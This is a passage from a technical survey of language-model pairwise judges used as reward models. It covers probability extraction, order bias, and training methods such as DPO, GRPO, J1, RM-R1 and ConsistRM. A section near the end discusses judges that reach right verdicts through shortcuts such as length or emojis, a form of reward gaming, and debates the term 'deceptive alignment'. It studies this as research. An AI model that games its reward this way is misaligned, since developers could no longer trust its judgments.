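Wang, Zhang and Choi looked for the verdict where the prompt's format placed it, and otherwise used the last position at which verdict tokens had more than half of the total probability. Reading token probabilities still depends on which ones the provider returns. OpenAI's interface, for instance, returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for two letters but not for a scale of 99 scores.

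**Repeated samples.** The comparator judges the pair several times at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning trace varies, and the preference probability is the share of verdicts for response 1. If response 1 wins 9 of 10 samples when it comes first and 6 of 10 when it comes second, the estimate is 15/20, or 0.75. This works with any model that can vary its output, but it requires a lot of compute and the estimate is imprecise. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$ for $k$ samples, or about 0.1 for these 20. Taking more samples in a single order would reduce the random error but not the order bias.

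**Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the comparator to state its confidence. Shaik and colleagues, for example, requested a whole number from 0 to 100 before the verdict. If the comparator picks response 1 with a confidence of 85, $p$ is 0.85. If it picks response 2 with a confidence of 55 after the swap, $p$ for response 1 is 0.45, and the average is 0.65. The extra number adds very few output tokens, and the method works even when the provider hides token probabilities.

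However, language models favour round numbers. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 99 in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, multiples of five received an average probability of 0.036 each, while the numbers next to them received 0.002 each. A stated confidence of 85 may therefore indicate little more than that the model is fairly sure.

**A difference of scores.** The comparator gives each response a score, and a function such as the sigmoid converts the difference into a probability:

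$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_1 - s_2)\big).$$

Suppose the scores are 4 and 2 in one order and 3 and 3 in the other. The average difference is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 if $\beta$ is 1, but 0.62 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.88 if $\beta$ is 2. The scores do not determine $\beta$, so the developer has to fit it to preference labels. Equal scores always give 0.5, whichever response the comparator would have chosen if asked for a winner. This is a serious weakness when the scores come from separate prompts, because such scores often tie, as Landesberg found.

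| Method | Response 1 first | Response 1 second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Share of 10 samples | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Probability in words | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Difference of scores, $\beta = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

All four methods favour response 1 here, but they would give different rewards. Only a comparison with human votes could show which reward is closest to the actual vote share.

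### The most likely token or the whole distribution

Evaluators usually keep only the most likely verdict and ignore the probabilities of the others. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested how much this loses, using GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B without further training. They ran all three forms of judgment with and without a written explanation.

They used two benchmarks, RewardBench and MT-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs with labels that people checked by hand, although the better response to its maths and code questions is the correct one. From MT-Bench they took the 1,132 pairs on which all human voters agreed. They compared the most likely verdict token (the mode) with the probability-weighted average of all verdict tokens (the mean) for every pair.

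The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Each case is one judge with one form of verdict, with or without an explanation, on MT-Bench or on one of RewardBench's four categories. The pattern is clear enough, though the cases are not independent because they share models and data.

When the verdict is a score, the mean can show a preference that the mode misses. In an invented example, a judge gives response 1 a score of 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and gives response 2 the same scores with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the mode produces a tie. The means are 7.3 and 6.7, which correctly reflect the judge's lean towards response 1.

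Ties of this kind explain most of the gain. On the 17% of RewardBench pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal, the mean picked the right response 72% of the time, while a tie gets only half credit. That difference alone would add almost 4 points, and with separate scores and no explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. On pairs where the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. With the same set-up, the three small models gained 17 to 19 points on the reasoning category. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 64.8% to 81.9%.

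The researchers also tried other ways of comparing two score distributions. One penalizes responses whose score is uncertain on the low side, and it did slightly better than the plain mean in several tests. Another computes the chance that a score drawn for response 1 exceeds one drawn for response 2, minus the chance of the reverse. The differences between these methods were mostly well under a point, while the mode was clearly worse than all of them. For a developer, using the distribution rather than just its mode therefore matters much more than which of these methods is used.

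When the judge can answer only A or B, the mean and the mode agree within a single order, because both pick the response with more than half of the probability. The mean's advantage therefore comes entirely from combining the two orders, not from ties within one order. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench when the judge named the better response. "Letters" averages the two verdicts, and "probabilities" averages the token probabilities.

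| Judge | Letters, no explanation | Probabilities, no explanation | Letters, explanation | Probabilities, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 59.6 | 69.7 |

As on MT-Bench, the small models performed poorly without an explanation. Prometheus-2-7B was then no better than chance, even with averaged probabilities. GPT-4o did slightly better without an explanation here, though not on MT-Bench. In the two scoring formats, by contrast, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases when scores were based on the mean.

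Wang, Zhang and Choi's explanation is that naming a winner is harder for a small model than scoring, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses in the distribution. That is plausible, but they tried only one explanation prompt per format, and all four judges date from 2024 or earlier. The advice to skip the explanation with a strong judge may well not apply to models since trained to reason at length.

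### Why probabilities collapse after reasoning

Asking a judge for an explanation can remove nearly all the spread from its verdict distribution. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this spread as a standard deviation, counting one verdict as 0 and the other as 1. When GPT-4o was asked to name the better response on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. If a verdict has probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, 0.3 at $p = 0.9$ and still 0.03 at $p = 0.999$. An average of 0.002 therefore means that almost every probability was practically 0 or 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell only from 0.318 to 0.215.

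This happens because the model writes its reasoning before its verdict. The trace already contains something like "so the first answer is more useful", and any letter other than A would contradict it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict token as a transcription of a decision the model has already made in prose. Asking for only the letter did not help in that study. The other verdict letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one chance in 20 billion, and the most likely alternatives were punctuation marks.

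In symbols, the probability that the comparator picks response 1 is an average over all the traces $t$ it might write:

$$P(1) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(1 \mid t).$$

Suppose 70% of possible traces favour response 1, 30% favour response 2, and the verdict token matches the trace's conclusion with probability 0.999. Then $P(1)$ is about 0.70. But a developer who generates one trace and reads the token probability for response 1 will see either 0.999 or 0.001. That number measures how clearly the trace states its conclusion, while most of the comparator's uncertainty comes from which trace it generates.

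Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI* that many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, and that the probabilities exceed 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured format. The small differences that remain can be misleading. In their tests of three Qwen3.5 models that checked answers, the probability of the verdict token tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong. They instead estimate confidence from the judge's trace, for example from whether its separate checks support the final verdict. They tested this on judges that verify claims, so it is not yet clear how well it would work for comparing two condolence letters.

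The collapse also changes how order bias appears. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared GPT-4o's preference probabilities in the two orders on RewardBench. The mean absolute difference was 0.086 with an explanation and 0.087 without, so the explanation barely changed the average size of the bias. But the mean squared difference was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. The mean squared difference can be almost as large as the mean absolute difference only if most differences are close to 0 or 1. This means that GPT-4o completely reversed its verdict on a few pairs when it gave an explanation, and shifted by smaller amounts on more pairs when it didn't.

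Squared error against human votes was also higher with an explanation. When the prompt allowed ties, GPT-4o's error on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, including those where voters disagreed, was 0.132 with an explanation and 0.097 without. GPT-4o's spread was weakly correlated with disagreement among the voters (0.19 with an explanation and 0.27 without). Llama-3.1-8B's spread had no such correlation when it named a winner.

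### Sampling several traces

Sampling several traces and counting the verdicts directly recovers the lost uncertainty. Averaging the token probabilities after each trace gives nearly the same number as counting, because each probability is already close to 0 or 1.

Developers often reduce the count to a majority verdict. This discards the probability again, but it can raise accuracy. If a comparator's samples are independent and each is right with probability 0.7 on some pair, the majority of five is right with probability 0.84. When each sample is right with probability 0.4, that figure falls to 0.32. Voting makes the comparator's more common answer more likely to be the verdict, whether or not it is correct, so it reduces random errors but makes systematic errors worse.

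Majority voting has produced modest gains. Taking the majority of five votes raised the average accuracy of Xu, Liu and colleagues' comparator over ten benchmarks from 74.8% to 76.2%. Their rubric writer always picks the most likely token, so the five votes presumably share one rubric and any mistake in it. Liang and colleagues varied the number of votes from 1 to 16 and found that an untrained Qwen3-4B improved only erratically, while their trained version improved steadily. A developer who needs a preference probability for training would do better to keep the share of votes for each response, since the majority verdict is the same for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote.

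Sampling takes the most compute of the four methods. Ten traces in each order for all 28 pairs among eight responses would take 560 calls per request. In practice, a training run has enough compute for only a few samples per pair, and these should be split between the two orders, because extra votes in one order cannot correct that order's bias.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging verdicts

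When the two orders give different verdicts, the result can depend on whether the developer combines the verdicts or the probabilities. Suppose the preference probability for response 1 is 0.95 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Combining the verdicts gives a tie, because each response wins once. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.675, so response 1 wins. The average takes into account that the preference was much stronger in one order than in the other.

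A simple model shows why this works. Let $d$ be the log-odds that an unbiased version of the comparator would give response 1, and let $b$ be a constant push towards the first position. The two readings are then

$$p_{\text{first}} = \sigma(d + b), \qquad p_{\text{second}} = \sigma(d - b).$$

If $b$ is larger than the size of $d$, the two verdicts conflict and averaging them always gives a tie. But the average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 exactly when $d$ is positive, so it still identifies the better response. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.18, and their average is 0.55. This understates the preference, since the unbiased probability would be 0.62. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.62 exactly if the order bias were constant, but real order bias may not be.

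Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging the verdict distributions from both orders before choosing a verdict made Llama-3.1-8B, which has strong order bias, much more accurate. With an explanation and the option of a tie, its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then averaged. It rose to 73.1% when they averaged the distributions first and then took the most likely verdict. On MT-Bench the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. Both methods use the same two model calls.

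GPT-4o gained far less. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.1% to 88.4% when it wrote an explanation before its verdict, and from 89.3% to 90.3% when it didn't. Its verdicts conflict less often between the two orders, and after an explanation its probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that averaging them adds little. For example, if the two orders give 0.999 and 0.001, the result is a tie by either method.

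Keeping the average as a fraction is also better than rounding it to a winner. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the distributions and then rounding improved accuracy but raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because rounding assigns a full win even when the two orders conflict. Keeping the fraction gave an error of 0.222 and the same accuracy to within 0.1 points.

The number of verdict options makes a smaller difference. Llama-3.1-8B was most accurate on RewardBench with a plain choice between two responses, at 74.2%, compared with 73.2% when it could declare a tie and 70.0% on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, the five-point scale had the lowest squared error against MT-Bench votes, 0.087 compared with 0.101 for the plain choice, with nearly the same accuracy. A finer scale may therefore suit a strong judge whose output is used as a probability, while a weak judge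 does better with the plain choice.

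## Training the comparator on preference labels

A language model can act as a comparator with only a prompt, but developers usually get better verdicts by training it on labelled pairs. Each training example has a request $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $l$ for the preferred response. The label does not include a reason for the preference, so if the comparator reasons before its verdict, that reasoning must come from another source. The methods below differ mainly in which source they use.

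### Training on the verdict alone

The simplest method leaves reasoning out. The comparator reads the pair and answers with a letter, and training raises the probability of the correct one. Mahan and colleagues use the ordinary next-token loss

$$-\log \pi(l \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the comparator assigns to a piece of text. The loss is 0.22 if the correct letter has probability 0.8, and 1.61 if it has probability 0.2.

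This loss is close to that of a scalar reward model. If A and B are the only possible tokens, the probability of A is $\sigma(z_A - z_B)$, where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw scores the network gives the two letters. Both designs therefore minimise the same function of the difference between two scores. A scalar model computes each score from one response alone, while a comparator computes both from the whole pair.

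Training on the verdict takes little compute, and the resulting probabilities can reflect how divided the labels are. If the labels on many similar pairs split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest when the comparator gives the more popular side a probability of 0.7.

### Training on written reasoning

To train a comparator that reasons, a developer needs reasoning traces, and preference data sets rarely contain any. One solution is a recipe from 2022 called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. The model writes a trace $t$ and a verdict for each pair, the developer keeps the traces whose verdict matches the label, and the model then trains on the kept text. The loss now covers the trace as well as the letter:

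$$-\log \pi(t \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log \pi(l \mid x, y_1, y_2, t).$$

The filter works well for maths problems, because bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. A comparator has only two possible verdicts, so bad reasoning produces the right one about half the time. Suppose that 4 of 10 traces reason soundly and reach the right verdict, while the other 6 give reasons but in effect guess. About 3 of the guesses will be right, so about 3 of the 7 traces that pass the filter will be bad examples.

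Mahan and colleagues also tried using the traces that fail. They paired a trace that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict on the same example, and applied DPO:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(t_w, l_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_w, l_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t_l, l_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t_l, l_l)}\right).$$

$w$ marks the right trace and verdict, the subscript $l$ marks the wrong ones, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. All the probabilities also depend on the request and the responses, which the formula omits. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the right trace and halves that of the wrong one.

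In the example with ten traces, guesses are about equally common among the right and wrong traces, so their influence roughly cancels out. Sound reasoning appears only among the right traces, so contrasting the two groups should favour it more than filtering does.

A developer can also show a model the label and ask it to write a justification. This produces a trace for every pair, including those the comparator gets wrong, but the model writes each trace to defend a conclusion it already knows.

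### How these methods compared in 2024

Mahan and colleagues applied all of these methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained the comparators on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of responses to general requests, and tested them on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which was not used in training. The accuracies are percentages, and the generative models' scores come from majority votes over 32 samples.

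| Comparator | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.25 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 67.75 | 77.8 |
| Trained on verdicts | 73 to 74 | 78.9 |
| Trained on its own filtered traces | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| DPO on right and wrong traces | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Asking for reasoning in the prompt added more than 15 points on UltraFeedback without any training. Training on filtered traces then added nothing, which would make sense if many of the kept traces had reached the right verdict by luck. DPO matched verdict-only training and a scalar reward model on familiar data, and beat verdict-only training by 3 points on RewardBench.

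The advantage on unfamiliar data was larger in a second experiment, which took its training pairs from UltraInteract, a set of maths, coding and logic problems whose labels are based on correct answers. On the held-out pairs, the scalar model and the verdict-only comparator reached about 94%, ahead of DPO at 90.2%. On the reasoning category of RewardBench, the scalar model scored below chance. The verdict-only comparator scored 70.8%, below the untrained model's 76.6%, while DPO reached 87.2%. Outside reasoning, DPO scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 78.0%.

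The comparator generalized poorly when trained on reasoning it had not produced unaided. Training on justifications written with the label visible matched DPO on both training distributions but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. Training entirely on traces from GPT-4, a much stronger model, gave 62.6% on UltraFeedback, also below the untrained model. When only the first round used GPT-4's traces and the next two used the comparator's own, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.7%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a small model learns to imitate reasoning from another source on familiar pairs but writes something different on new ones.

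A language model supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so the 73.9% measures agreement with another model's ratings. This experiment therefore does not test whether the method matches human judgments, although Mahan and colleagues present it as a way to do so.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

With reinforcement learning, the developer no longer needs a stored set of traces. The comparator takes the place of the policy. It writes several traces for each labelled pair, and GRPO makes the tokens of the better-rewarded traces more likely. The usual reward depends only on the verdict $\hat{l}$:

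$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If six of eight traces reach the right verdict, each correct trace gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect, so it makes sense to remove pairs that the starting model always judges correctly.

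This reward treats uncertainty differently from the next-token loss. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer response 1, and the comparator picks it with probability $p$. The expected reward is $0.4(2p - 1)$, which is highest at $p = 1$, when the comparator always picks the majority's choice. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to remove the variation between traces that would show how divided the raters were.

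### J1: training without human labels

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. They built each pair so that they knew which response was worse. For 17,000 requests from real users, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the rejected response misses part of what the user asked. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected response has a wrong final answer. The models received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

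Training on synthetic pairs raised the larger model's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where a known answer decides the label, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on 10,200 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 59.2% on the first set and from 56.4% to 60.3% on the second. A scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters, trained on ten times as many pairs, reached 68.3% on the human votes. Synthetic pairs seem to be good training for finding errors, but they did little to improve the larger model's predictions of human preferences.

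An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with DPO, so comparing its scores with J1's gives a rough comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks better, most clearly for the small model. On the pairs with known answers, the 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored 52.8% against 59.2% for J1, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 70.2% against 72.9%. On human votes, the larger EvalPlanner scored 65.6% and the larger J1 scored 66.3%.

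Small differences in such results deserve little weight, as one of J1's own tests shows. Whitehouse and colleagues changed the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1. Under standard GRPO this should make no difference, because only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. Yet the retrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench, 2.6 points lower on RM-Bench and 6.3 points lower on a 205-pair instruction-following benchmark. If the implementation standardised rewards in the usual way, these changes are random variation between training runs.

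The researchers also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the comparator is right in both orders. The main results above come from models trained on both orders with only the correctness reward. The table shows how the consistency reward changed the 8-billion-parameter model's results on the pairs with known answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training of the 8B model | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Verdicts that change |
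|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders, correctness reward | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

The consistency reward made verdicts more consistent but did not improve their average accuracy. More than a quarter still depended on the order in which the two responses were presented.

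Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the preferred response the higher score. It did so on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. If ties count as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost exactly the comparator's average, so comparing 53.8% with the comparator's 43.9% exaggerates the difference between them. The pointwise judge's advantage here is that it cannot have order bias.

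### Reasoning against direct verdicts on the same data

J1 doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributed, since every version reasoned. Two other projects trained a direct-answer baseline on the same pairs.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes comparators with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and the +1/−1 reward. The researchers started from DeepSeek models that already reasoned at length, so they supplied no reasoning traces. Of the roughly 420,000 pairs they assembled, GPT-4o labelled 80,000, a program produced 180,000 by checking answers, and 160,000 came from existing preference collections. Training drew most heavily on one of those collections, Skywork-Reward, which combines labels from several sources.

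Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained six comparators, three of which started from ordinary instruction-following models. These three first learned to imitate about 8,700 reasoning traces justifying the labelled choice, written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then went through reinforcement learning with the +1/−1 reward on a larger set that included Skywork-Reward pairs, code and maths. The other three started from DeepSeek models that already reasoned at length, so they skipped the imitation stage.

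The RM-R1 prompt instructs the comparator to classify each request as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, the comparator solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the responses. For a chat task, it writes and applies a weighted rubric. These steps resemble the separate solution and request-specific rubric that help untrained judges, but one model does everything in a single trace.

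The table compares models that answered directly with models that reasoned first. "RRM" stands for the models in *Reward Reasoning Model*.

| Model | Test | Source of the test labels | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 7B | PandaLM Test | People | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| RRM, 32B | PandaLM Test | People | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| RRM, 32B | RewardBench, reasoning | Mostly correct answers | 90.9 | 98.3 |
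| RRM, 32B | RewardBench, hard chat | Checked by people | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RewardBench, all | Mixed | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RM-Bench | Planted or checkable errors | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RMB | GPT-4 ratings, checked by people | 65.9 | 73.0 |

Reasoning helped most where the comparator could check something. The gain was only 2 to 3 points on human preference labels, and the larger RRM lost 4 points on hard chat pairs. The 7-point gain on RMB is the best sign that reasoning also helps with general requests, but RMB's labels started as a language model's ratings. A comparator that reasons may agree with them partly because it evaluates responses as another language model would.

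Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the improvement that Chen and colleagues report, although they conclude that it is insufficient alone. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench before training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Adding the rubrics and the sorting of requests raised the score to 90.8%, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4%. The imitation stage also made training more stable. Without it, the reward of a 14-billion-parameter model dropped sharply near the end of training.

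After the imitation stage alone, RM-R1 averaged 79.2% on the three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for a model trained on the same pairs without traces. This gain seems to conflict with the earlier result for GPT-4's traces. RM-R1's base model was four times as large as Llama-3.1-8B and its teachers were stronger, so either difference might explain the conflict. Both projects use the same remedy, which is to train the comparator on its own traces after it has imitated another model's.

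### Rewarding scores as well as a winner

The +1/−1 reward pays the same for a narrow preference as for an overwhelming one. NVIDIA trained a much larger comparator, based on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, with a reward that also uses the size of the preference:

$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1} - G_{h1}| - |P_{h2} - G_{h2}| - |P_r - G_r|.$$

$P$ is the comparator's prediction and $G$ is the label. The subscripts $h1$ and $h2$ mark the two helpfulness scores, and $r$ marks the six-point ranking. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction receives a reward of 0.

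Take the boiled-egg request again, and suppose a human rater gave the two responses 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. The comparator predicts 3 and 2, with a ranking of 3. It is off by 1 on the first score, by 0 on the second and by 1 on the ranking, so

$$R = -0 - 1 - 0 - 1 = -2.$$

If the script could not read the output, the penalty of 10 would come on top.

When eight traces all favour the right response, they get the same binary reward, but this reward can still differ between them, so GRPO can learn from the pair. However, the formula does not account for which side of the midpoint a ranking falls on. If the label is 3, which slightly favours response 1, predictions of 2 and 4 earn the same reward, although the prediction of 4 favours the wrong response.

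Penalizing absolute error also pulls predictions towards the median label. If 70% of raters would give a ranking of 2 and 30% would give 5, a prediction of 2 has an expected error of 0.9, and a prediction of 3 has an expected error of 1.3. As with the binary reward, the best strategy is to predict the majority's label, which leaves out any disagreement among raters.

NVIDIA trained the comparator on human labels from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, along with synthetic safety data, and showed it every pair of responses in both orders. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test set rose steadily during training. NVIDIA did not compare this reward with the simpler one, so the results support the training method as a whole but don't show whether the extra reward terms helped.

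### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

None of the rewards so far depends on the quality of the reasoning. A trace that finds a factual error and a trace that praises the layout receive the same reward if they end in the same verdict. Reinforcement learning therefore reinforces sound reasoning only to the extent that its verdict matches the preference label more often. Where the better response also tends to be longer or tidier, judging by length or tidiness can match the label nearly as often.

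An example in Chen and colleagues' paper shows how hard this is to spot. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The trained comparator gives accuracy the highest weight in its rubric and faults the response it rejects for listing vision loss, which it calls untypical of the disease. The researchers present this as a judgment based on content. But vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina, so at least one of the comparator's reasons is doubtful even though its verdict matches the label.

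The style of the reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. *Reward Reasoning Model* searched traces for keywords and found signs of self-checking in 63% of the trained comparator's traces, up from 53% before training, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the share of human raters' reasons that the comparator also gave. They used HelpSteer3, whose raters had written down why they preferred a response, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Another language model then matched the comparator's reasons with the human ones, using each reason at most once.

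In one example, a user wants advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human rater gave four reasons, including that response A omits the app's name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 gave three of the four. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but gave none of them, instead citing that response's emojis and its statement that it kept to the limit. Across the data set, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human reasons almost 50% less. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

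"Right for the wrong reasons" describes this finding better than the researchers' term, "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue different goals later, and nothing in these experiments points to such an intention.

### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues then made the match with human reasons part of the reward:

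$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

The verdict term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reasons term is higher when more of the human reasons appear, and higher still when they come early in the list:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{matched}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k},$$

where $n$ is the number of human reasons and $k$ is a position in the comparator's list. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the comparator's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. The sum is $1 + 2/3 + 3/4$, and dividing by 4 gives 0.60. If the matches came third, fourth and fifth instead, the reward would be 0.36. A wrong verdict makes the total zero in either case. The multiplication matters, because when the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the comparator began to give verdicts that contradicted its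 own reasoning.

They trained two Qwen3 models with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for the verdict alone. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The first two rows give accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the share of human reasons matched.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
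| JudgeBench | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Human reasons, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and the comparator made vague remarks such as "Response B is more detailed" more often. With the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared. The verdict reward was nearly the same throughout both training runs, so a developer who watched only accuracy on the training data would not have noticed the difference.

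The better comparator also trained a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with each comparator and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the starting model scored 41.1%, compared with 62.0% after training with the verdict-only comparator and 69.1% with the comparator rewarded for its reasons. On hard prompts the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap. This is the most direct evidence that a comparator's reasons matter for training, although a language model, not people, graded the responses.

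It isn't clear that the human content of the reasons caused the improvement. The form of the combined reward could also explain it, because that reward can differ between traces that all reach the right verdict and so gives GRPO more to learn from than a binary reward does. A control experiment with reasons written by a language model would have helped separate the two explanations. In creative writing, the comparator's reasons matched human reasons only slightly better after training than before. Training on HelpSteer3 may have done more to keep the comparator from getting worse than to teach it to judge stories as people do.

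The method also needs written explanations from human raters, which are scarce. A competing comparator, GRAM-R², relies instead on a large volume of data. According to Wang and colleagues, it used more than a million preference and reasoning examples from other sources. It scores 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, close to Wang and colleagues' own results, but these accuracies don't measure how often its reasons are sound.

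### Learning from its own verdicts

Two methods from 2026 try to improve the training signal without asking people for reasons. ConsistRM, by Liang and colleagues, replaces the human label with one the comparator produces. The comparator judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for response 1 or +1 for response 2. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label.

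Suppose five of eight verdicts favour response 1 (−1 each) and three favour response 2 (+1 each), for an average of −0.25. If three of four earlier labels favoured response 2, their average is 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the label is response 2, even though most of the current verdicts favour response 1. Without this memory of earlier labels, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.4% over five benchmarks after training, slightly below its untrained score of 70.9%. With it, the model averaged 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels.

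Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to filter the training pairs, removing those on which all eight initial verdicts were correct. A developer without labels could not apply this filter.

ConsistRM also gives a bonus of 0.1 to traces whose verdict matches the self-made label and whose text most resembles the other traces for the same pair. This rewards agreement among traces even when they are wrong. For example, a comparator that always prefers the longer response and always explains that it is more thorough will be perfectly consistent. In practice, the self-made labels' agreement with human labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training, so such errors did not become dominant, but this figure does not measure the quality of the reasons.

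*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to compare both responses and analyses of those responses. In the second task, the model sees two analyses of the same pair, one that led to the right verdict and one that led to the wrong one. At inference, the model writes eight analyses and uses the one it generated with the most confidence as an anchor. It compares the other seven with the anchor and takes a vote among those that beat it to reach the final verdict.

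A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 73.5% over four benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the second task raised the average to 75.2%, and the voting procedure raised it to 76.4%. The first gain is more informative, since the voting procedure needs up to 15 calls per pair.

ReflectRM trains the comparator to criticise reasoning, but it labels analyses by whether their verdicts are right. An analysis that favours a response for its emojis and happens to pick the right one counts as better than a careful analysis that picks the wrong one. Qin and colleagues argue that comparing analyses reduces this risk, because the model has to learn only which is more reasonable. That may hold on average, for the same reason that DPO worked better than filtering, but comparing analyses cannot expose a shortcut that usually leads to the right verdict.

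Both groups tested their comparators on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study and model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning on labels | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
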